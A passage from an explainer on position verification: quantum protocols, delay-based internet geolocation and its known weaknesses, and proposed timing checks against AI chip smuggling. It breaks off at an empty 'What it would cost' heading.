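1. Verifier A's source tries to make a pair of entangled photons. One waits in a loop of fibre at A and the other goes to the prover.
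2. Each verifier sends the prover one random bit, timed so that the two bits arrive within a few nanoseconds of each other.
3. The prover combines the bits with ⊕. The result selects one of two polarisation angles for its measurement.
4. The prover tells both verifiers whether its detector registered a photon. Verifier A measures the other photon at an angle that it has chosen at random.

The verifiers then check that the prover's answers match each other and arrived on time, and that the results are correlated strongly enough to pass the Bell test. Correlations this strong are exclusive, much as entanglement is, so two colluders on opposite sides of the region who share no entanglement can't both give answers this strongly correlated with A's results.

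The equipment ran 250,000 trials per second. The team collected the data on two days in autumn 2024 and divided them into 335 runs. The 232 runs from the first day lasted two minutes each and tested for colluders who share no entanglement before a trial. Of these runs, 224 passed. The 103 runs from the second day lasted four minutes each and allowed for a little entanglement, and 102 passed. The team set the threshold so that colluders within the assumed limits would pass a run with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion.

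A pass certifies that something inside a certain region performed a quantum operation that depended on the challenges. Along the line between the verifiers, this region is about 79 metres long. The best possible classical protocol would have a region spanning the whole distance between the verifiers, 2.47 times as long. A classical protocol with the same delays as the experiment would have a region with 4.53 times the volume. The quantum region is as large as it is because the signals ran through cables at 86% of the speed of light and the prover took time to measure, while the analysis assumes colluders can signal at the full speed of light and compute instantly.

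The team assumed that the colluders' entanglement averaged at most 0.000008 per trial, measured by "robustness", which is 1 for a perfect pair and 0 for particles with no entanglement. The experiment's own source emitted a pair in only about one trial in 350, but it still averaged about 0.002 per trial, 250 times the limit. Colluders who shared two pairs of the quality the source produced could break the protocol as the team ran it. Anyone able to build the prover's equipment could presumably also build the equipment for this attack.

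The team used one challenge bit from each verifier, and longer challenges would make collusion harder. The team calculates that challenges of 229 bits and six times as many trials would force colluders to share or send at least one three-level quantum particle per trial. With 999 bits, colluders with fewer than eight qubits would need more than 120 quantum operations. The team also expects that faster electronics and radio or laser links could shrink the region to the size of a large room, even with verifiers many kilometres apart.

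### Photons that never arrive

The Bell test requires the equipment to detect more than two-thirds of the photons. The NIST team detected over 81%, which is feasible within a building but not over long distances. Ordinary fibre loses about half the photons every 15 kilometres, and about 99% over 100 kilometres.

Photon loss is also a problem for the BB84 protocols, because cheats can report wrong guesses as lost photons. A colluder measures each qubit in a random basis and passes on the basis and the result. When the strings reveal that the basis was wrong, the colluders claim that the photon never arrived. The guess is wrong half the time, so the protocol is insecure once an honest device would lose half its photons.

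In 2025, researchers proposed that the prover declare which photons have arrived before it can know the measurement basis. The verifiers send the photons early and test only the declared ones, so the prover cannot withdraw a declaration after learning that the basis is unfavorable.

That protocol repeats one-qubit rounds in sequence. Escolà-Farràs, Škorić and Speelman (2026), in *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution*, prove a similar result for many qubits in a single round. If the prover must declare at least k photons and the strings have n bits, the colluders' chance of passing without errors is at most 3 × 0.854ᵏ, as long as each holds no more than q qubits, where

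4q ≤ n − k/4 − log₂n − 7.

With 1,000-bit strings and at least 100 declared photons, for example, colluders with up to 239 qubits each pass less than once in two million attempts. This bound holds however many other photons went missing. But the proof again relies on a random function, and no computer could store that function's table for 1,000-bit strings.

The proofs needed repair. An early version of the single-round proof didn't fully account for the measurements colluders can make when deciding what to declare. Escolà-Farràs and colleagues also found a gap in the 2025 proof. Colluders can declare a photon only when the string they have intercepted suits them, so the strings are no longer evenly distributed in the rounds that count, which the proof had overlooked. The October 2026 version corrects both problems, with some help from ChatGPT. Neither correction changes the protocols. Escolà-Farràs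 and Speelman later raised the protocols' tolerance for wrong bits from 3.7% to just under 14.64%.

Commitment is hard for the honest device because it has to detect that a photon has arrived without disturbing its polarisation, and then store the photon until the strings arrive.

### A request at a random moment

*Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026) describes a protocol that withstands colluders with any finite amount of entanglement, provided that time is continuous. Because Buhrman and colleagues' attack works on every protocol, it had seemed that designers could at most make it require a lot of entanglement.

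The verifiers send the prover a BB84 qubit, which it stores. At a random moment within, say, the next second, one of the two verifiers, chosen at random, asks for the qubit back. The prover immediately returns it to that verifier, which checks the arrival time and measures the qubit. The verifiers repeat this for many rounds because a colluder who guesses which verifier will ask is right half the time.

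Suppose the left colluder has the qubit. If the left verifier asks for it, the colluder hands it over. If not, the right verifier may have asked at the same moment, so the colluder has to teleport the qubit to its partner. Each moment at which a request could come therefore uses up an entangled pair. If time is continuous, a second contains infinitely many such moments, so no finite supply of pairs is enough. Buhrman and colleagues' attack assumes that messages can come at only finitely many times, so the two theorems don't contradict each other.

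The result depends entirely on treating time as continuous and exactly measurable, but no real clock can measure it exactly. Behera and Goyal point out that a physical system with limited energy can pass through only a limited number of distinguishable states per second. A real clock can therefore distinguish only a finite number of moments, s, at which the request could come, and the universal attack applies again. The attack still takes more resources than honest participation. For m rounds with r qubits in storage, the honest parties' effort grows roughly in proportion to r + m, while the colluders need quantum memory roughly in proportion to s × r × m. If the verifiers can distinguish a billion moments in a one-second round, the obvious attack takes about a billion pairs per round, while the honest prover has to store a single qubit for up to a second.

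A better clock widens the gap without adding work for the honest parties. The best optical clock that Behera and Goyal cite runs at about 1.12 × 10¹⁵ cycles per second, but transmission and detection also limit how many moments the verifiers can tell apart. Faster colluders can also use any extra time that the verifiers allow the prover, so the more extra time they allow, the further apart the possible moments must be.

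The current guarantee for real clocks is also weak. Behera and Goyal's explicit bound on the colluders' success shrinks by only one part in 10 million per round. Getting it below one in a million takes at least 138 million rounds, or more than four years at one second per round. The obvious attacks would presumably fail much sooner, so the weakness may be more in the proof than in the protocol.

Behera and Goyal also assume that the colluders send each other only ordinary messages, not qubits, during the protocol. They note that this still covers the standard teleportation attacks. Beigi and König had needed the same restriction for some of their proofs, but called it "less natural" in position verification, since a colluder who can intercept and store photons could probably also send them.

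### Verifiers without quantum equipment

Apart from some variants, these protocols need a quantum link between a verifier and the prover. Liu, Liu and Qian showed in 2021 that ordinary messages can be enough if the prover has a quantum computer. In the classical attack, colluders can agree on their random numbers beforehand. But a quantum computer can pass a test showing that its answer contains fresh randomness, which nobody elsewhere could have known in advance. Two colluders on opposite sides of the claimed point then can't both produce the same answer in time.

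According to Behera and Goyal's survey of earlier results, this protection holds however much entanglement the colluders share in advance. But the proof assumes that the colluders can't solve a mathematical problem called learning with errors fast enough, and it treats a hash function as perfectly random. A second construction doesn't need the ideal hash, but it requires a preset limit on how many qubits the colluders send each other while they prepare. A faster algorithm for the underlying problem could break the security of either construction. Kon and colleagues point out that the honest prover also needs a quantum computer that corrects its own errors.

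Kon and colleagues replace the quantum computer with several simpler devices that share entangled particles and play a Bell-type game. Each verifier sends each device a random string. The device hashes the strings it receives to get its question in the game, measures its particle accordingly and sends the answer to every verifier. The verifiers check that the devices score higher than any plan made in advance would allow, and that every verifier received the same answers. A high score means no other player can reliably predict a device's answer. Colluders who send answers to different verifiers from different places therefore have to guess, and sometimes contradict each other.

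Because of the hash, Kon and colleagues don't need to assume a small limit on entanglement. In the universal attack, the right colluder prepares for every string the left one might have received, so it would have to compute the hash of each string. The proof assumes a limit on how many times the colluders can compute the hash. Every two bits the verifiers add to their strings halve the advantage the colluders can gain this way. This proof, too, treats the hash as perfectly random.

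The devices can be close together, for example in one data centre, but the verifiers must be placed so that a colluder cannot influence one device's answer after learning the other devices' questions. Kon and colleagues describe a game that is secure with one arrangement of verifiers and open to attack with another. They say that existing Bell-test equipment could run the protocol.

Girish and colleagues propose using position verification to prove that a GPU is operating inside a US data centre without revealing where. In their scheme, the prover encrypts its replies to a stream of position checks and commits to the encryption key. It can later prove a statement about its past location, such as that it stayed within a permitted region, without disclosing anything else. The scheme gets its security from the underlying quantum protocol, but the limit on how much entanglement colluders can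 share is half as high.

A GPU can't measure a photon, however, so its owner would have to install quantum equipment next to it. The protocol would then locate that equipment rather than the GPU. A key or a seal would have to link the two, and an owner who could defeat that link could leave the equipment in the permitted data centre and move the GPU elsewhere.

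## Internet delay as a measure of distance

An ordinary internet server can time a reply from a device on another continent, with no quantum equipment at either end. Network engineers have estimated positions from such delays since the early 2000s, at first to choose a web page's language or restrict a service to certain countries. They time the replies from landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. But internet replies take much longer than the speed of light requires, so the distance limits are loose, and the usual way of tightening them no longer guarantees that the device is within them.

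### Overlapping discs

Each landmark's round-trip time limits how far away the responding device can be, so the device must lie within a disc of that radius centred on the landmark. If the same device answered every landmark, it must be where all the discs overlap. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004) introduced this method for internet addresses.

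Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, give an example with landmarks at Bourges in central France, Cromer on the English coast and Randers in Denmark. Suppose a device is at most 500 kilometres from Bourges, 500 from Cromer and 800 from Randers. At light's speed in a vacuum, these limits correspond to round trips of about 3.3, 3.3 and 5.3 milliseconds. Four cities show how the discs combine:

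| City | From Bourges (limit 500 km) | From Cromer (limit 500 km) | From Randers (limit 800 km) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 440 km | 310 km | 730 km | Yes |
| Amsterdam | 610 km | 250 km | 560 km | No |
| Paris | 200 km | 460 km | 990 km | No |
| London | 530 km | 190 km | 860 km | No |

The Cromer disc contains all four cities, but only Brussels is also in both of the others. The three discs overlap in an area that is roughly Belgium. Adding landmarks can shrink this area but never enlarge it, and most make no difference. When Weinberg and colleagues timed replies between test computers and 250 landmarks, a large majority of the discs were too big to change the result. Nearby landmarks were more likely to shrink the area, but a distant one in the right direction sometimes cut a strip off it.

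Each disc limits the position of whatever sent that reply. Treating the overlap as the position of one device assumes that this device sent all the replies, but colluding provers with copies of the same key can violate that assumption.

### Why replies arrive late

Light would need about 6 milliseconds for a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai. According to IAPS, the average internet delay between them is about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

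Part of the excess comes from detours. Cables follow practical routes instead of straight lines, and network companies choose paths according to capacity and their agreements with one another. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travels through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. Each router along the way also takes time to process the message, and on a busy line the message waits in a queue.

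Landmarks can avoid most of the queueing delay by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply. Repetition doesn't remove the delay from a detour that every message takes. If the fastest reply arrives 60 milliseconds after its challenge was sent, the speed of light in a vacuum limits the device to within 9,000 kilometres of the landmark, which is correct but seldom useful.

### Calibration turns a limit into an estimate

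Landmarks know one another's positions, so they can measure how delay usually relates to distance. In Gueye and colleagues' method, each landmark times replies from all the others and plots the round-trip time T against the distance x. It then finds the straight line

T = mx + b

that stays below all the points but as close to them as possible. The intercept b allows for fixed delays, and the slope m for detours and anything else that grows with distance. The line may not imply a speed faster than light in glass. When an unknown device replies after a time T, the landmark puts it within (T − b)/m.

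Weinberg and colleagues show one landmark whose line corresponds to 93.5 kilometres per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in glass. For a reply after 20 milliseconds, and leaving out any intercept, the choice of speed makes this difference:

| Assumed speed | Radius of the disc | What could make the disc too small |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum, 300 km/ms | 3,000 km | Only a faulty landmark or a predictable challenge |
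| Light in glass, 200 km/ms | 2,000 km | A faster medium, such as a microwave link |
| Calibrated, 93.5 km/ms | 935 km | Any connection better than the best in the calibration data |

The vacuum-speed disc proves that whatever replied was inside it. The calibrated disc is a statistical estimate, because physics allows a device to have a better connection than any of the landmarks had. Gueye and colleagues considered this "clearly unlikely", which is reasonable for an ordinary internet user but less so for someone who can choose the connection to pass the test.

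In their own tests, Gueye and colleagues used delays from 2002 and 2003 among 42 computers in Western Europe and 95 in the United States, treating each computer in turn as the unknown device. They used the centre of the overlap as the estimate, and the median error was 22 kilometres in Europe and 95 kilometres in the United States. The overlap contained the true position every time. A class at Stanford reproduced the results in 2018. However, Gueye and colleagues seem to have fitted each landmark's line to all its delays, including the delay to the computer being located. A line fitted below that delay can't underestimate the computer's distance, so the discs were almost certain to contain its true position.

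Weinberg and colleagues ran a harder test, on 190 computers around the world that were not used in the calibration. The overlap missed the true position about 10% of the time, and was at least 5,000 kilometres off about 3% of the time. They also tried three more elaborate methods, which treat a slow reply as evidence that the device is not close to the landmark. These missed about half the time or more. Most participants measured their delays in a web browser on Windows, which added noise, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the elaborate methods. But a late reply never shows that a device is far away, and heavy traffic alone can make such a method fail.

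Weinberg and colleagues repaired the simple method by setting a minimum speed for each landmark's line, which limited the effect of network congestion during calibration. They also drew a second set of discs using the speed of light in glass, and discarded any calibrated disc that didn't touch the area where the second set overlapped. If the remaining discs still disagreed, they kept the largest group with a common area. The repaired method found all 190 computers, though failures on these same computers had prompted the repairs.

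Some designers accept a known failure rate from the start. A later design note by IAPS proposes a calibration curve with about 95% of the observed points below it, so about one point in 20 has a distance greater than the curve allows for its delay.

### Servers that were not where their owners claimed

Weinberg and colleagues had developed their method to check the claims that virtual private network (VPN) companies make about where their servers are. A VPN passes a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere, called a proxy, so that websites see the proxy's address. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Zachary Weinberg was using a VPN to study censorship when he noticed that a server supposedly in Saudi Arabia, but actually in Germany, didn't block gambling sites.

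The study covered 2,269 servers belonging to seven companies, which together claimed to have servers in 222 countries and territories. One company advertised servers in North Korea, Vatican City and Pitcairn Island. Weinberg and colleagues called a claim false if the overlap of the discs missed the claimed country entirely, credible if the overlap was wholly inside it, and uncertain otherwise. Where the overlap crossed a border, they could sometimes determine which country the server was in from lists of known data centres or from groups of servers that evidently shared a building.

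They found 989 claims credible, 642 uncertain and 638 false. In 401 of the false cases, the server wasn't on the claimed continent. The false claims were mostly for countries where few companies rent out servers, while the actual servers were in places such as Germany, the Czech Republic and the United States, where hosting is cheap and reliable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Commercial VPN Ecosystem* (Khan, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2018) found that 5% to 30% of the servers tested, belonging to 10% of the companies, seemed to be outside the advertised country.

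These companies only had to get the claimed country listed in the databases that most websites use to look up the location of an internet address. They were not trying to defeat a timing test. A company that expected one could have delayed its replies until the discs were large enough to include the claimed country, which would have changed the verdict on its claim from false to uncertain.

A server could also have exploited the way Weinberg and colleagues took the measurements. About 90% of the servers ignored direct timing requests, so the researchers sent messages from Frankfurt through each server to the landmarks, which added the delay between Frankfurt and the server. They estimated this added delay as 49% of the round-trip time of a message sent through the server back to themselves, and subtracted it. A server that delayed only the message back to Frankfurt would have made them subtract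 too much, so it would have seemed closer to every landmark than it was.

More recent measurements look better for the industry, but they covered easier cases. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, 2026) tested 221 server addresses from four large VPN companies in March and April 2025, in 14 countries where hosting is mostly easy to find. A location database put 24 of them in the wrong country. Another 24 failed a second test, which required a reply within 1 millisecond to a measuring device in the same city. The paper equates 1 millisecond with a distance of at most about 200 kilometres. If that was a round-trip time, even light in a vacuum could cover a distance of only 150 kilometres each way, so the conclusion that a passing server was nearby doesn't depend on calibration. The failures are weaker evidence, since a server in the right city may have had a slow connection.

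### Adding delay to move the estimate

A device can't make its replies arrive early, but it can delay them by a different amount for each landmark. Suppose two landmarks are at 0 and 2,000 kilometres on a line, with a device halfway between them. Each landmark's limit on the device's distance is 1,100 kilometres, which is 100 more than the true distance. The device could therefore be anywhere from 900 to 1,100 kilometres along the line, and the centre of this range is its true position.

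To appear to be at 1,500 kilometres, the device delays its replies to the left landmark by 5 milliseconds, the time light in glass would need for an extra 500 kilometres each way. The delay measured at the left landmark now allows any position up to 1,600 kilometres. The device would also have to make its replies reach the right landmark 5 milliseconds sooner, which it can't do. The range is now 900 to 1,600 kilometres, which still includes the true position. Its centre has moved to 1,250 kilometres, half as far as intended.

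*Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) simulated 2,500 attacks of this kind on constraint-based geolocation, using delays among 50 research computers in North America. Each computer in turn acted as the cheat, with the other 49 as landmarks, and tried to appear at 40 places in the United States and 10 on other continents. The attempts to appear overseas missed by at least 4,947 kilometres. Within North America, cheats who calculated the extra delay from the speed of light in glass had a median error of 1,143 kilometres, and those who knew the landmarks' calibration had a median error of 671 kilometres. The three Canadian computers still managed to appear in the United States 65% of the time without knowing the calibration and 89% of the time with it.

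The attack enlarges the overlap, so a verifier can reject any result whose overlap is too large. Gill and colleagues tried a limit of 1 million square kilometres, about the area of Texas and California together. Cheats who used the speed of light in glass passed this test 36% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they tried to shift their apparent location by less than 1,000 kilometres. These figures count every attempt that kept the overlap below the limit, whether or not the cheat appeared in the intended place. Cheats who knew the calibration were more accurate, but they had to add more delay, which made them easier to catch, and only 17% of their attempts passed.

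All of this assumes that the verifier reports the centre of the overlap as the device's position. If the verifier instead accepts a device only when the whole overlap is inside permitted territory, added delay can cause a refusal but not an acceptance.

Gill and colleagues found that more sophisticated methods, which also use the route each message took, were easier to fool. An adversary whose network connects to the internet at three or more widely separated points can invent routers inside that network and report whatever delays between them support the false location. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2017) showed in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* that the limits on forging a location also fail unless the timed message is an unpredictable challenge protected against tampering.

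### Checking a claimed position

More recent systems add signatures and allow for some landmarks being dishonest too. VerLoc, which Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz published in 2022, gives the most likely position with a confidence score. IAPS's design note reports a median error of under 100 kilometres in Europe, with 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers. But a cheat needs only one large error, and the median doesn't limit how large the errors can be in the other half of the estimates.

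*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far a device could be from the position it claims. The system is designed for blockchains, whose members may earn more by claiming to be somewhere else. Suppose a landmark is 600 kilometres from the claimed position, and its timing measurements show that the device is at most 700 kilometres from the landmark. The device could be up to 100 kilometres past the claimed position in the direction away from the landmark, or up to 1,300 kilometres from it in the opposite direction, on the far side of the landmark. Landmarks on other sides are needed to rule out the larger error. The system takes the tightest limit in each direction and reports the largest of these as the uncertainty in the device's position.

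A dishonest landmark could help a colluding device by reporting a delay that is too short. To tolerate up to 10% dishonest landmarks, the system ignores the tightest 10% of the limits in every direction. Sheng and colleagues prove that the device is then never farther from its claimed position than the reported uncertainty. The proof assumes that every honest landmark overestimates the distance, and whether it does depends on the calibration. In their data, delays of 30 milliseconds corresponded to distances from about 400 to 1,500 kilometres. Their calibration curve follows the greatest distance seen at each delay, but a new device could still be farther away than that.

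They tested the system on 450 measuring devices in the United States that reported their positions honestly:

| Landmarks | Uncertainty under 100 km | Uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% of devices | 80% of devices |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

They then had 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico claim positions in the United States. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 kilometres, so a limit of 1,000 catches every false claim, but it also rejects 5% of honest devices, even with 450 landmarks. Raising the limit to 1,500 kilometres reduces that to 2% but misses 10% of the false claims. Dishonest landmarks make the choice harder, and Sheng and colleagues report an error rate of 12% when only 2% of landmarks are dishonest.

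The simulated cheating consisted only of stating a false position. The measuring devices couldn't run the software that signs replies, so the tests used ordinary timing messages. Sheng and colleagues also tested eight devices in Europe and South America that connected through VPN servers in the United States. The detour lengthened the delay and made the false claims more obvious.

Sheng and colleagues' comparison of calibration methods also shows how much uncertainty increases without calibration. With 450 landmarks, their own curve gave an uncertainty under 1,000 kilometres for 95% of honest devices, compared with about 85% for Gueye and colleagues' straight lines and only 67% for the speed of light in glass. The share would be lower still at vacuum speed. So for about a quarter of honest devices, passing the test depends on an assumption about typical networks.

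### Replies that seem faster than light

Sometimes the discs don't overlap. Suppose a landmark in Frankfurt gets a reply from an internet address in 4 milliseconds, and a landmark in Singapore gets one from the same address in 6. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the first reply came from within 600 kilometres of Frankfurt and the second from within 900 kilometres of Singapore. The two cities are about 10,000 kilometres apart. Light would take more than 60 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to a device near Frankfurt and back, so a single device could not have sent both replies.

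The delays come from two devices that share one address. Many large services use this arrangement, called anycast, to place servers in several locations under one address, and the network directs each user to one of them. In 2015, Danilo Cicalese and colleagues published a tool that detects and counts these servers by looking for delays that a single device could not produce. Anycast can also mislead people who study the internet. Singh and colleagues found that the same internet address could connect customers of different VPN companies in the same country to different buildings.

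This conclusion holds only if the discs are calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum. When calibrated discs fail to overlap, the more likely reason is that one of them is too small. Gueye and colleagues' method gives no position in that case. Even with vacuum-speed discs, the conclusion depends on the landmarks' clocks and recorded positions being correct. Alpay and Alpay's impossible delay, for example, seems to have come from an incorrect record of a station's location.

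The same test can expose a copied key. If one key validly signed both replies to fresh challenges sent at nearly the same time, and the discs do not overlap, the key is in at least two places. Colluding provers can avoid detection by delaying their replies until the discs overlap, so an overlap never proves that there is only one device.

### A better line than the public internet

Added delay makes discs larger, but a connection faster than the calibration allows for makes calibrated discs too small. Mark Gondree and Zachary Peterson, whom IAPS quotes, wrote in 2013 that the method has to assume the distant sites do not share a private link much better than the public internet. They acknowledged that companies renting dark fibre might undermine this assumption.

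Suppose the reply after 20 milliseconds came over a straight private fibre from a device 2,000 kilometres away. The calibrated disc has a radius of 935 kilometres, so it would put the device more than 1,000 kilometres too close to the landmark. The glass-speed and vacuum-speed discs would still contain the device. Calibrated discs are therefore reliable only if Gondree and Peterson's assumption holds in full. Glass-speed discs are reliable as long as no link is faster than ordinary fibre, and vacuum-speed discs are reliable on any network.

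A private line to only some of the landmarks can do more harm than one to all of them. If every disc is too small, they may not overlap, and the verifier knows that something is wrong, but if only some are too small, the discs can still overlap in a place where the device isn't. Gueye and colleagues described this case but expected it to be very rare, because they were considering ordinary differences between networks. An adversary could cause it deliberately by using the fast line for some landmarks and the public internet for the rest.

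IAPS estimates that a single strand of dark fibre rents for roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month from Gdansk to Kaliningrad. At the same rates, a 2,000-kilometre line would cost about $120,000 to $1.9 million a month. An organisation that already leases such a line could also send the replies over it for almost nothing, since they carry very little data. Gill and colleagues noted in 2010 that many large online companies had already built their own wide-area networks. The assumption could fail for such companies even if they did not intend to cheat.

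## How delay-based location checks for AI chips work

Checking an AI chip is easier in one respect than locating an unknown server, because a regulator enforcing export controls doesn't have to find out where the chip is. It only has to establish that the chip is too close to a landmark in a permitted country to be in a forbidden one. In their 2024 IAPS proposal, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne call this the anti-smuggling problem and separate it from the harder task of finding a chip that could be anywhere. A single landmark is enough to rule out smuggling if the disc of possible chip locations around it stops short of the border.

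### Why regulators want to know

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of tens of thousands to a million. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China.

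In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, has no reliable way to follow a chip after its first export. It can send inspectors, but a determined smuggler can fool them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, after the real servers had gone to China. Such replicas would fail a check that requires the chip to sign a random number.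 Avellar and Grunewald add that similar checks could later help governments monitor an international agreement on AI.

Satellite positioning can locate a GPS receiver to within a few metres, but it is a poor way to verify where an AI chip is. The signals are weak and often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and the chip would need an antenna. More seriously, the signals can be faked cheaply. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to do it for about $200. Receivers that resist such fakes need extra hardware, which a crowded chip has little room for, and the encrypted signals are reserved for military use. Positioning by internet address or nearby radio networks is no safer, and one demonstration of fooling it cost less than $120.

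### The check, step by step

No regulator has settled on a final design, but the proposals agree on the main steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique attestation key in each chip and keeps the matching public key. Recent Nvidia GPUs already have such a key.
2. A central registry records who bought each chip and where the buyer says it will run.
3. Once the chip is in use, a landmark in a permitted country sends it a random challenge and starts a clock.
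4. The chip signs the challenge and returns the signature.
5. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. It repeats the exchange many times and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
6. The verifier compares this limit with the distance to the nearest forbidden territory, and with the location in the registry.

The landmark has to do the timing, because an owner who controlled the chip's clock could make a message's journey look as short as he liked. IAPS's summary of the method would allow this, since the chip sends a message containing the current time, but IAPS notes elsewhere that the landmark's own clock is sufficient. It doesn't matter who requests the check. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS asks the exporter or the owner to start one, and the nearest landmark carries it out.

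A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own. It sits in a server whose main processor, called the host, receives the challenge, passes it to a small security processor inside the GPU, and sends the signed reply back. The host runs the owner's software, so it can delay or drop messages, but it can't produce the reply without the key. It could forward the challenge to a GPU in another country, but this would add to the round-trip time.

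The time the GPU takes to sign also adds to the measured delay. Brands and Chaum's remedy is to sign after the timing ends, but this works for a GPU only if the GPU itself sends the quick, timed replies. If the host sent them, the landmark would measure the distance to the host, and the GPU could be abroad and sign later.

The registry matters most for chips that don't answer. If a smuggled GPU's new owner never connects it to a landmark, the verifier gets no measurement from it and will notice its absence only if it knows which chips to expect. Transformer reports that smuggling usually happens in transit, when the chips are in crates and can't reply. The scheme can detect such a theft only when a chip fails to check in from its intended data centre.

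A chip that fails the check may still be where it should be, so failures need follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald propose using timing for initial detection, then sending inspectors or requesting a video tour if something looks wrong. They also suggest that BIS could request a specific chip by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. IAPS discusses a harsher response, in which chips slow down or stop working if their location can't be verified, but the location check doesn't require this capability.

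### Singapore and the Taiwan Strait

How well the check works depends mostly on the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden territory. The table gives straight-line distances from four possible landmark sites to the nearest part of mainland China or Hainan, and the latest reply that would still rule it out:

| Landmark | Nearest point | Distance | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at glass speed |
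|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Southern tip of Hainan | 1,970 km | 13.1 ms | 19.7 ms |
| Osaka | China's border with Russia and North Korea | 960 km | 6.4 ms | 9.6 ms |
| Taipei | Pingtan, on the Fujian coast | 180 km | 1.2 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Hsinchu, Taiwan | Pingtan | 130 km | 0.9 ms | 1.3 ms |

If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, it isn't in southern China (not counting the small islands that China holds in the South China Sea), whatever cable, radio link or satellite its owner uses. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away, has plenty of time to reply. In 13 milliseconds, a signal in ordinary fibre can go out and back along 1,300 kilometres of cable. Even if the host and the signature used up 5 milliseconds, the cable could still be 800 kilometres long, more than twice the direct distance. So one landmark in Singapore could clear chips across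 much of peninsular Malaysia, one of the places where Grunewald says smugglers set up their shell companies.

The whole margin across the Taiwan Strait is about a millisecond. Suppose the landmark is in Taipei and an honest chip is in Hsinchu, about 65 kilometres away. A round trip over straight fibre would take 0.65 of the 1.2 milliseconds allowed, leaving about half a millisecond for detours, routers, the host and the signature. If the landmark were in Hsinchu, a signature that took 1 millisecond would make every chip fail, even one in the same room as the landmark.

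Subtracting a millisecond for the signature would be unsafe because it would allow an extra 150 kilometres, more than the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. For the check to work here, the maker would have to get the chip to reply in a small fraction of a millisecond. Even that wouldn't be enough on Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs a few kilometres off the Chinese coast.

### The price of a strict limit

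IAPS suspects that the vacuum-speed rule might fail to clear more than half of honest chips. It bases this on what it calls a moderate amount of experimentation, so the figure is not a measured error rate.

In one of IAPS's examples, a Japanese company puts a chip in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, 400 kilometres away. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. If it travels at the speed of light in glass, the chip is within 933 kilometres of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it can't plausibly be in China. The edge of that circle is only about 25 kilometres from the Chinese border. If the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum instead, the radius is 1,400 kilometres and the circle includes Shanghai, so the chip fails the check even though it is in Tokyo.

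In IAPS's second example, the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, which gives a radius of 4,848 kilometres even at the speed of light in glass. Neither rule clears the chip, which is the correct result.

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 chips, 20 of them in a forbidden country, and each chip that answers is the one in the registry. If the vacuum-speed rule fails half the honest chips, it clears 490 and leaves 510 to investigate, including all 20 smuggled ones. A chip picked at random from the 510 would have about a 4% chance of being smuggled, compared with 2% before the check. A looser rule that failed only 5% of honest chips would leave at most 69 to investigate, and up to 29% of those would be smuggled. But under that rule, an owner with a faster link could get some of the smuggled chips cleared.

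IAPS accepts the looser rule for now. It argues that a faster link would take far more effort than dark fibre, because the signal has to switch from fibre to radio or laser and back, which adds delay. It also thinks that route traces and network operators' records might reveal the faster link. If the problem proved serious, the verifier could switch to vacuum speed later. This reasoning seems reasonable when the chips' owner is a company with a reputation to protect, but less so when it is a state, which may already own such a link and may not care much about getting caught.

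The verifier doesn't have to choose one rule in advance, because the landmark measures the same round-trip time under both. The verifier can record a chip that passes at vacuum speed as cleared, and one that passes only at glass speed as cleared unless the owner has an unusually fast connection. Inspectors could then spend some of their time on the second group.

A closer landmark would make the strict rule easier for honest chips to pass. A landmark in Tokyo would be about 1,080 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so it could allow 7.2 milliseconds, the time light in a vacuum would take to travel there and back. A signal to a chip across town and back would normally need only a small part of that time. Taiwan is an exception because the border is too close for a nearby landmark to solve the problem.

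Each landmark also needs protection. IAPS cites a study in which an adversary who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. The anti-smuggling check is more vulnerable because it may rely on a single landmark, and whoever controls it can report any delay they like. IAPS therefore sees landmarks inside China as a risk, though the simpler check doesn't need any there.

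### What it would cost

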